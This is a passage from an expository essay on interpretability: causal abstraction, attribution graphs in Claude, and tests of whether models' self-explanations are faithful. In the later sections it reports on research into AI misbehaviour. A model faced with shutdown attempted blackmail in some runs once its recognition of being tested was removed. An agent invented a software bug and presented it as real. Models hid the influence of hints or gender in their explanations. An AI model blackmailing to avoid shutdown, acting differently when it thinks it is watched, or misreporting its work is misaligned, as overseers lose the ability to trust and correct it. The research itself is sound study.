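Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combine several simple models, so that the network can follow one order for some inputs, another for others, and no particular order for the rest. In two toy tasks, these combinations accounted for more inputs than any single model at every level of accuracy. If this is right, "Did it add x and y first?" might have one answer for 2 + 3 + 4 and another for 7 + 1 + 5. But a middling accuracy could also mean that GPT-2 uses a procedure nobody has thought to test.

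The test can distinguish between networks when the maps are simple. Geiger, Lu and colleagues compared two networks that judged how the meanings of two sentences were related. The BERT-based network scored 88% on a hard benchmark, and its internal states partly matched a model that works through the sentences phrase by phrase. The other network scored 46% and showed no such match.

### Does everything compute everything?

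Philosophers have long worried that tests of this kind are too easy to pass. On an early view, a physical system runs a program if we can match its sequence of states to the program's. A rock warming in the sun would then count as running a word processor, because we can label its successive states as those of the program. Hilary Putnam and John Searle made such *triviality arguments* famous (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). In 1996 David Chalmers replied that a system runs a program only if it divides into parts whose causal relations mirror those of the program's parts. Labelling a rock's states after the fact does not meet that requirement.

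Causal abstraction requires an algorithm and a network to match in their effects under intervention. Even so, many algorithms can fit the same network if the alignment map can use any reversible function to recode a layer's activity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with such maps and under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task.

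The first assumption is that the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are. The second is that every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart. The third is that, for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to it. The fourth is that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare unit in each layer. The fifth is that the network solves the task.

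The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Each input produces a distinct pattern of activity, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the pattern, calculate the value of the algorithm's variable, and use that value as one of its coordinates. When a researcher changes the coordinate, the map converts the change into activity that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The spare units preserve the information needed for later steps. In effect, the map contains the algorithm, and the network only has to provide distinct patterns and a way to produce each output.

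The two-step network violates the second assumption because it puts (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) into the same state, so no map could match it to the order that starts with y + z. But large networks may rarely discard so much information. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, language models of the usual design almost surely meet the second assumption when their weights are random.

The final assumption limits "every algorithm" to algorithms that give the same outputs as the network. The theorem therefore does not imply that a network for adding numbers also plays chess. It concerns only the steps between input and output, but people are asking about those steps when they want to know whether a network recommended a flat because of its value.

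### Maps that supply the answer

The theorem shows that a map exists but doesn't show that anyone could find it. To test whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues repeated distributed alignment search with maps of increasing complexity. The most complex maps were reversible neural networks.

In one task, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to classify the pairs as alike if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. Using linear maps, the researchers could find variables for these comparisons in the early layers, but much less accurately in the third. Using non-linear maps, they found them almost perfectly in all three layers. The most complex maps achieved over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

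The other task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the two names recur in the same order or the reverse order, and this determines which name to output. The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm to randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy.

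This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can solve the task. The most likely explanation is that the maps learned to solve the task themselves and to write into the model whatever activity would produce the right name. If so, a perfect score is evidence about the map, not about the model's reasons. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names outside its training data, its accuracy was low.

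The results from different stages of training are more encouraging. The largest model began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers matched it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers matched it perfectly later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance. We would expect this if training gradually built the variable into the model, leaving less for the map to compute. Sutter and colleagues find that interpretation intuitive but say they cannot justify it formally. They add that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so these maps may also have learned part of the task.

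### Thousands of readings of one network

Restricting the maps does not guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute *exclusive or*, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively.

They first found 85 *circuits*, smaller networks made from some of the network's units and connections, that gave the right answers by themselves. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to interpret its units as logical operations, such as "and" and "or", that matched every unit's activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, 45,543 in total.

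They also chose two algorithms for exclusive or first, and then looked for groups of units that could carry the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms matched the network with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, and there were 159 ways to place them that achieved this accuracy. These placements assigned variables to groups of units without first rotating the activity, so the result does not depend on the elaborate maps that Sutter and colleagues used.

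In further tests, Méloux and colleagues widened the network's hidden layers from two units to five. The median number of interpretations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the numbers, up to about four functions. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

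These counts include explanations that do not give rival reasons. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they attribute different algorithms to the network or place the same algorithm in different parts of it. If a network represents the judgement "both inputs are 1" in two places, one might be a backup for the other, but the network does not have two different reasons. Also, a circuit that can compute the answer on its own may not be what produced it in the full network.

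### Which maps should count?

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's consequence. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of the network after some translation of its activity. They are inclined to allow any reversible translation, because a match gives a researcher control. She can use the translation to work out what to change in the network to give a variable a different value, and the algorithm to predict what will follow. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements is a good explanation of what it does.

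One example uses the task with two pairs of objects. The first circuit checks each pair separately and then compares the results. The second checks the first pair but calculates the final answer directly from all four objects, so it has no step for the second pair alone. A map can still provide a variable for the second pair, because the result for that pair follows from the final answer and the result for the first pair. The second circuit therefore implements the first. But to change only the result for the first pair, a researcher would have to rewrite two of the second circuit's rules at once.

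Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that an explanation is good mainly because it predicts behaviour in new cases. Suppose a child succeeds at this task with shapes and faces. If she does so by checking each pair and comparing the results, she should also succeed with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. An artificial map fitted to her responses to shapes and faces would give no reason to expect this.

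They are less convincing when they minimise the experimental evidence. They write that Sutter and colleagues found it very difficult to identify the required maps and could not learn them even with multi-layered reversible networks. That is true of one algorithm in the pairs task, which carried the first object forward and stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map. But the researchers learned almost perfect maps for the algorithms that compared the objects and for the algorithm for names. The stronger evidence against those maps is that the map for names failed on new names.

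Geiger, Harding and Icard also say that if we want to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, it is hard to see what more we could ask for than a match. Their claim bears on reasons because "Why did it recommend this flat?" is a question about one occasion. But the earlier network suggests that we can ask for more. Its price unit turns off its distance unit, so when a flat is both cheap and near, the network recommends it because of its price.

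Two algorithms can both recommend flats that are cheap or near. One recommends a flat if it is cheap and otherwise checks the distance. The other recommends it if it is near and otherwise checks the price. Both recommend the same flats, but for different reasons when a flat is both cheap and near. The network matches only the first, because its hidden units are in the same state for every cheap flat, whether or not the flat is near.

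We can add layers and spare units that record the distance without affecting the recommendation. If the theorem's other conditions hold, some map will match this larger network to the second algorithm too. But the price still produced the recommendation, so allowing every map gives the wrong answer in a clear case. Any acceptable way to make "the reason" precise must give the right answer in clear cases. The theorem therefore shows that we cannot allow every map when we look for a network's reasons, but it does not show that networks lack determinate reasons.

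The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. One argument for it is that later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear map can extract. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a large pretrained language model carries a causal variable non-linearly, but they cite small networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly. Allowing only linear maps could therefore miss real variables. The restriction also does not guarantee a single answer, since the one-step network matches several orders of addition under linear maps.

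Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this will help. They think it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more unit, and simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. Researchers also have no agreed way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy. The same dispute arose over probes, and Sutter and colleagues say that nobody resolved it.

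Generalisation is easier to test. A researcher can fit the map on some names, prices or currencies and check it on others. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task. Requiring generalisation excludes maps that have memorised their training examples, which makes it the most useful of the three requirements. But more than one algorithm can still meet it. In the one-step network, both orders of addition generalise to every set of numbers.

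### Deciding when two interpretations are the same

If many interpretations fit a network, some may differ only in how people describe them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They define equivalence relative to a level of detail and a class of permitted maps, because the comparison becomes trivial if every map is allowed, as Sutter and colleagues showed.

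The test compares two networks without needing a description of either algorithm. For each network, it creates variants by altering parts that do not matter to the task, assuming this leaves the algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether a network's internal activity resembles that of its own variants more than that of the other network. If there is no consistent difference, the two networks are *congruent*.

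They tried this on networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for the task and generated 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers and compare the result with the correct sequence, and the other two count them to find duplicates. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

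In this example, outputs alone cannot show which of two rival reasons a network used. With three numbers instead of ten, both kinds of network reject the list 1, 2, 2. A sorting network rejects it because there is no 3 in the last place, and a counting network rejects it because 2 appears twice. In a list of this length, a number is missing exactly when another is repeated, so no list could reveal which reason a network used, but its internal activity can. The earlier counters of merits and of shortcomings are not rivals in this way, because relabelling the values of one variable turns it into the other.

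Sun and Toneva also tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them, so the test seems to work on real language models. However, it depends on knowing which parts are irrelevant, and it can show that two models work alike without showing how either works.

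### When several abstractions fit

A network's choice can have a determinate reason even if several abstractions fit the network, because the abstractions may describe the same process in more or less detail. In the task with two pairs of objects, Sutter and colleagues tested one algorithm with a variable for each pair's result and another with a variable for the first pair only. Both matched the trained network almost perfectly under non-linear maps, but they do not conflict, because the second only leaves out a variable that the first includes. Similarly, "it recommended the flat because it was good value" and "it recommended the flat because of its rent and floor area" can both be true, because they can describe the same reason at different levels of detail.

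Two abstractions are rivals only if they disagree about something that happened in the network. The algorithm that checks price first and the one that checks distance first are rivals when a flat is both cheap and near. The theorem guarantees that such rivals can both match if we allow any map. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible map can match an algorithm to a network that does not carry it out, but they did not find a tie between rivals in either of the tasks described here. Pîslar and colleagues used linear maps to test rivals, the three orders of addition. None fully matched the middle layers of GPT-2, so there was no tie between perfect matches there either.

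A network's computation can have a determinate explanation even when rival accounts of it are perfectly tied. The connections in the one-step network show that it adds all three numbers together, so no pair is the correct answer to "Which pair did it add first?" The question is based on the false assumption that the network added one pair first, and there is no hidden or indeterminate fact about the order.

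The network that computes exclusive or is a harder case. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. The algorithms involve different intermediate judgements, and if both match the network perfectly, we cannot use interchange interventions to choose between them. But if the inputs are 1 and 0, changing either one would change the answer, so on every interpretation the network answered 1 because the first input was 1 and the second was 0. That reason is determinate even if it is indeterminate whether the network made the intermediate judgement that the inputs were "not both 1".

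## What has been found inside trained networks

Most of the example networks so far were invented or small enough to examine completely. By tracing what produced individual outputs, researchers have begun to learn how often large trained networks resemble the overdetermined examples, such as the equal-weights case.

### Redundant parts and backups

Mueller warned in 2024 that testing one part of a network at a time misses redundant causes. This applies even to parts that are not exact duplicates. Suppose two units both excite a third, and either alone drives it nearly to its maximum. Together they drive it only slightly higher, so removing either has little effect, and the researcher may conclude that neither matters. The two units might respond to different things, one to geographical terms and the other to political terms, while both make the names of countries more likely.

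Trained networks seem to have spare capacity. Mueller points out that researchers can delete parts of a network, or train a smaller network to imitate it, without losing much performance. This is only indirect evidence that particular choices are overdetermined. A deleted part may have duplicated another part, but it may also have done nothing or mattered only for rare inputs.

The evidence for backups is more direct. Some of it concerns attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over when researchers disable the heads that normally complete a sentence with the right name, the task that Sutter and colleagues later tested with Juana and Kristi. McGrath and colleagues found a similar kind of self-repair, called the Hydra effect. Mueller classes both the backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

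Like Billy's stone, a backup head makes the process harder to study without making the reason for a choice indeterminate. Mueller expects ablation to reveal the main part, and to reveal the backup only after someone has disabled the main part. That is right only if the backup is an imperfect substitute. If it were a perfect one, ablating either part alone would not change the output and so would reveal nothing.

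Mueller recommends that researchers also switch on inactive parts and see whether the behaviour appears. In the equal-weights case, this would mean adding a fifth feature to a flat that has four. The method finds parts that can produce an output, including many that ablation misses. It does not show which part produced the output on a given occasion, because a backup would also pass the test.

When Mueller wrote, researchers had not yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where several parts are active at once and any one of them would be enough to produce the output. He thought parts with similar effects usually add to one another, so that removing one measurably lowers the score. This makes the parts easier to find, but it doesn't settle which of them was the reason. In the equal-weights case, for example, every feature measurably raises the sum even though none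 of them was needed.

The same can happen in a language model. Suppose its score for "A" is five points above its score for "B", and no part contributes more than one point to that gap. If the contributions add, researchers can detect every contributor, but the model would still pick A after removing any one of them. So a choice can be overdetermined even when every part has a measurable effect on the scores. We should expect this wherever a choice has a wide margin and many small contributors.

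### How a language model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced individual outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic. Because a single neuron in such a model often takes part in many unrelated tasks, they built a stand-in for the model, in which 30 million features approximately reproduce what the neurons do. Many features respond to something a person can name.

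For each prompt, the researchers drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how features raised or lowered one another's activation and so affected the output. They removed the weakest links and grouped similar features by hand. They then changed some of the features in the original model to see whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

The graph for 36 + 59 contains two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the answer. In it, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer Claude gave.

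Two pathways produced the answer, but the reason for it is still determinate. The estimate alone leaves several candidates in the nineties, and the last digit alone leaves 15, 25, 35 and so on. The answer depends on both pathways, so they are joint causes, like the lightning and the match in the wet forest.

Lindsey and colleagues could also change the last digit without changing the rest of the answer. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active in many texts that do not look like sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for which Claude predicted the year 1995. That year is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18.

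A feature can also both promote and suppress an output. When Claude completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 make the wrong answer, 9, more likely, but they also supply the 9 used in the multiplication. A single figure for their net contribution to 27 would hide both effects.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features. Claude was right that the 6 and the 9 mattered, but the graph has a rough estimate of the sum instead of a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations people have written but learns to do sums by a different process.

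The reply would have been accurate for some other networks. Researchers have trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that do carry the one, and they can assign the steps to particular parts of the network. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) found that a single-layer network handles each digit in a separate stream and uses different methods for different positions. So even in a very small network, the explanation of how it added can differ between the first digit and the last.

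Larger models often use shortcuts. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, conclude that language models look only one digit ahead when they add. In 147 + 155, the tens digits sum to 9, so whether to carry a 1 into the hundreds depends on the ones digits, two places away. A model that writes the hundreds digit first and looks only one place ahead doesn't have enough information to determine the carry. The shortcut works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for more than two. Such errors are useful evidence of which method a model uses, because two methods can agree on most sums but get different ones wrong.

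In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a generalised helix, and they propose that the models add by combining the helices for two numbers. This need not conflict with what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, although it sounds quite different. A point's position along the helix's axis could encode a number's rough size, and its position around the axis could encode the last digit. The two accounts may describe similar processes in different terms, or the models may add in different ways.

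### Factors that researchers can change separately

Features in a trained network can be separate enough that changing one doesn't scramble everything else. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known case in which Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and it responded most strongly only when the bridge was the subject. When the researchers turned the feature up, the model kept mentioning the bridge, even when someone asked about the most calorific food at McDonald's.

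This shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but not that it was the reason for anything the model wrote before the researchers amplified it. Beckmann and Queloz also report doubts about *sparse autoencoders*, a common tool for finding such features. The tool can split one genuine feature into several, or pick up statistical accidents. If it splits one factor into five, a choice that had one strong reason will seem to have had five weak ones.

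Lindsey and colleagues provide better evidence that several factors can stay separate within one answer. They gave Claude prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". The graphs contained features for finding an opposite, for the idea of smallness, and for the language of the prompt. Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms made Claude give a word similar to "small" in the language of the prompt. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat made it give the opposite of "hot". Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

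An answer to one of these prompts therefore has three contributing factors, each with its own predictable effect. The experiment's main weakness is that its interventions were very strong. To turn opposites into synonyms, the researchers had to make the synonym features about four times as active as they are in an ordinary request for a synonym, and in the reported experiment they made them six times as active. As in Hornischer and Leitgeb's experiments, the effect of such a large change is weak evidence of how much a feature contributed originally.

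This limitation matters more when a model has two routes to the same answer. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut to Austin that skips Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento", so the Texas step can determine the answer.

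Lindsey and colleagues also inhibited each group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which pushes against the group instead of merely removing it. A strong push away from Texas might have overcome the shortcut even if the shortcut alone would have been enough to produce "Austin". The experiment therefore leaves open whether both routes were needed or each was sufficient on its own. If each was sufficient and both were active, this would be a case of the simultaneous overdetermination that Mueller was looking for.

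### How much the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from those successes, and even these graphs cover only a small fraction of what the model does. Part of each output comes from differences between the stand-in model and the real one, which the graphs include as errors that nobody can interpret.

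The graphs also treat where each attention head attends as fixed, rather than explaining it. This leaves a known gap in the example about opposites, because an important link between the ideas of opposite and largeness seems to work by changing where the heads attend.

Some predictions failed. Claude declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, since it has no information about anyone of that name. The graph suggested that features for unfamiliar names promote such refusals. But when the researchers switched those features on for a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, Claude did not decline. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

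Even in a complete graph, the first link in a chain of causes may have made no difference to the outcome. Mueller illustrates this with an example from Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. She ducked because of the boulder, and she survived because she ducked, but she would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a researcher can trace an output back to a feature through a series of real effects, even though the output would have been the same without that feature.

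### Unspoken steps and a choice between A and B

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a different method to look for considerations that a model uses but does not write down. They calculated how small changes in a model's activity affect its chance of producing each word, immediately or later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives a direction of activity for every word in the model's vocabulary. They can then see which words' directions are active at a given moment and exchange one for another while leaving the rest of the activity unchanged.

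One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction was active inside the model before it answered. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step, this kind of swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with the larger models Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

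Swapping spiders for ants took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers. This is good evidence that the model had identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs. If the direction for "spider" already included something of "eight", swapping the animals would in effect swap one answer for another, and both swaps should work at the same depth.

The experiments also show that the size of a part of the model's activity is a poor guide to its effect on the answer. For each unspoken step, the researchers recorded the model's typical activity and separated out the part that lay along word directions, which made up about 10–15% of the variation. Swapping this part redirected the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also held the relevant word directions fixed.

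In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed a model a record of its past choices between A and B, the latest of which was A. They then told it that the outcome had made it either happy or sad, and instructed it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, and to answer with one letter. After a happy outcome, directions for words such as "repeat" were active, and the model chose A. After a sad one, directions for words such as "switch" were active, and it chose B. When the researchers swapped these directions between the two prompts, both choices reversed.

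So an unspoken state helped to determine what the model chose. But "switch" is closer to a decision than to a reason for one. Saying that the model chose B because it had decided to switch doesn't explain why it decided to switch. It did so because the last outcome was bad, which we know from comparing the two prompts. The exchange shows the next step, from the decision to switch to the letter B. This case is also simpler than most, because the prompt named both strategies and supplied only one consideration.

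Some of what affects an output does not pass through these word directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The "Spanish" direction was active in both tasks but affected only the first. Results were similar across eight passages.

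The passage's language affected how the model continued it, but the model also carried that information in some form other than the word direction. Anyone who tested only the word direction might therefore wrongly conclude that the language had no effect. A failed intervention can mean that the researcher changed the wrong copy of a factor. The word directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, which leaves plenty of room for other copies.

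Some exchanges failed even in tasks that seem to depend on unspoken steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one cause is that the exchanges rely on single words, while many concepts have no single-word name. Their study and that of Lindsey and colleagues also examine Anthropic's own models, which outsiders cannot inspect in the same way. Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model.

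### Sorting the cases

These examples fall into four groups, according to whether researchers found one dominant factor, several separable factors, a backup, or no separable factor. We cannot estimate how common each group is, because researchers mostly publish the cases they managed to explain.

The evidence for *one dominant factor* is good in a few cases, usually when that factor is an intermediate conclusion the model reached. Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache, nausea and mildly abnormal liver tests. When they asked which one other symptom to check for, Claude suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned it. When the researchers inhibited these features, Claude instead suggested asking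 about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

The causes of the pre-eclampsia diagnosis look more like the strong-and-weak case. The features for pregnancy contributed most, those for blood pressure came next, and the other symptoms contributed less. The attribution graph gives this ranking but does not show whether the model would have reached the diagnosis if any one symptom had been missing. There is good evidence that Claude asked about the patient's vision because it suspected pre-eclampsia, but there may be no equally simple explanation of why it suspected pre-eclampsia.

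The evidence for *several separable factors* is strongest where researchers changed each factor and got a different, predictable result. They did this with the operation, the word and the language in the prompts about opposites. The evidence for the two pathways for adding numbers is nearly as strong, although the clearest intervention changed the last digit of a year in a citation.

*Backups* certainly exist, but it can be hard to tell whether a second factor was a backup or was already contributing to the choice. Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 as an assistant with access to a company's email. It read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. In 180 runs it never attempted blackmail. Directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active as it read, and in 71% of runs it wrote that the situation was a test.

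The researchers then removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments. The model called the situation a test in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. In most of the other runs it still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour but not the only one.

That is a fair conclusion about the whole set of runs, but the experiment does not show why the model refused in any single run. The model may have refused both because it recognised a test and because blackmail is wrong, or the ethical objection may have come into play only after the researchers removed the recognition of the test. To distinguish these, they would have to look for the ethical objection in the original runs and remove it there, first alone and then together with the recognition of the test.

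The evidence for *no separable factor* is the weakest, since a factor that researchers have not found may still exist. In another medical example, Claude suggested asking about chest pain when a man had been tired and short of breath for a month and had swollen ankles. Features for heart failure, for a blocked blood supply to the heart, and for heart symptoms in general all promoted this answer. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether Claude was comparing heart failure with a blocked blood supply, or whether the danger of a blocked blood supply had influenced it. Their method may have missed a clear reason, or there may have been only loosely related associations.

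Researchers can sometimes show that a group of features mattered without singling out any member. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when interrupted during a task and asked for them. They then tested it, without asking for reflections, on transcripts in which an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. After training, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 for openly admitting the invention to 1 for presenting the bug as real. Removing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised it back to 0.22.

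Together, these directions accounted for most of the improvement. The result does not show whether a few of them produced nearly all of it, whether many were interchangeable, or whether each added a little. To find out, researchers would have to remove smaller sets, and with 176 directions there are already 15,400 pairs to test.

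## How tests of faithfulness define the true reason

When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model usually writes something plausible. This *self-explanation* is faithful if it agrees with what actually produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues could tell that Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 was unfaithful because they had traced the sum inside the model. In most tests of faithfulness, researchers change the input instead of tracing the computation. They decide what the true reason was from how the answers change, then check the explanation against it. Each test therefore depends on a definition of the true reason, and the definitions disagree most when several factors were each enough to produce the answer.

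### Adding a hint

Many current tests follow *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which studied chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Researchers add something to a prompt that should push the model towards a particular answer, check whether the answer changes, and then search the reasoning for any mention of the addition. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) summarises the basic finding that biasing text changed models' answers significantly but that their reasoning did not mention it. In later work, some models wrote that they saw no hints in the question while the hints were influencing their answers.

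Turpin and colleagues also tested for social bias. As Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) describe the task in *Walk the Talk?*, each question asks a model to choose between two people when the text does not settle the matter, such as which of two volunteers is incompetent. Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence about each person, such as what they were doing, that could make either person a slightly more plausible choice. They found that models sometimes cited this evidence to justify a choice that came from a stereotype.

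Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited skills and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

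These tests treat the true reason as a but-for cause. If adding a hint changes the answer, the model would not have given the new answer without the hint, however many other factors contributed. A changed answer is therefore good evidence that the hint mattered. It is more controversial whether a faithful explanation has to mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning it.

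The test can also single out one factor that matters no more than the others. Suppose the equal-weights unit rejects a flat with four merits, then approves it when a researcher adds a fifth. The researcher would count the fifth merit as the true reason and look for it in the explanation. An explanation that named only the fifth merit would pass, while one that named only the other four would fail. But the unit would now reject the flat if it lost any one of the five. The fifth merit explains why the unit changed its decision, but it contributes no more to the approval than each of the others.

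### Counting the hints that had no effect

If a test counts only the cases where a model's answer changed, the model could pass by mentioning everything in the prompt. *Phi-CCT*, a measure that Siegel and colleagues proposed in 2025, prevents this by also counting the cases where the answer stayed the same. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train models as well as to test them.

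For each question, the researchers record whether the insertion changes the model's answer (*influence*) and whether the model's explanation refers to the insertion (*mention*). In their example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and says that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When they insert the word "secretly", the model says that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy.

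Phi-CCT is the correlation between influence and mention across a whole set of questions. Let *a* be the number of insertions that had influence and a mention, *b* the number with influence only, *c* the number with a mention only, and *d* the number with neither. Then

Phi-CCT = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

Suppose that 50 of 100 insertions changed the answer, and that the explanations mentioned 40 of those and 10 of the other 50. The score is then (1,600 − 100)/2,500, or 0.6. Perfect agreement would score 1. Cheah and colleagues assign a score of zero to a model that mentions every insertion or none.

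The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, to train two small open models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Some insertions were single words, such as adverbs, and others were suggestions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". For each model, the researchers chose insertions so that half changed its answers and half did not. An explanation earned a reward if it mentioned an insertion that changed the answer or omitted one that did not.

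After this training, Phi-CCT for inserted words reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. For suggestions, it reached 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. The base models had scored near zero. The highest score on question types not seen in training was 0.691.

Cheah and colleagues also trained copies of the models, by ordinary imitation of correct answers, to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. For inserted words, the correlation between these reports and the truth rose from −0.013 to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. Yet the same copies still tended to leave the influential words out of their explanations. So a model can learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it. (For suggestions, the paper prints the same pair of scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training, so one pair may be a copying error.)

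There are other reasons for caution. The researchers determined only once, before training, which insertions influenced the model's decisions. Training can change those decisions, and the researchers warn that part of the gain may come from decisions drifting towards the old labels. Skill with one kind of insertion also carried over poorly to the other. Llama trained on inserted words scored 0.178 on suggestions, but Qwen did not show the same effect.

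A deeper problem is that an insertion can become the reason for an answer without changing the answer. Suppose the earlier network, whose price unit switches off its distance unit, is given a flat that is near the office but expensive. The network recommends it for its distance. If a researcher then makes the flat cheap, the network still recommends it, but now because of its price, since the distance unit is off. Phi-CCT counts the price as having no influence because the answer is the same. The true explanation, "because it is cheap", would therefore lower the score, while the false explanation "because it is near" would raise it.

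The reward also favours mentioning no factors when no single factor is needed. The seven-merit flat in the equal-weights case would still be approved if any one of its merits were removed. A model that decided this way and learned the rule perfectly would explain its approval without mentioning any of the seven.

### Measuring how much each concept matters

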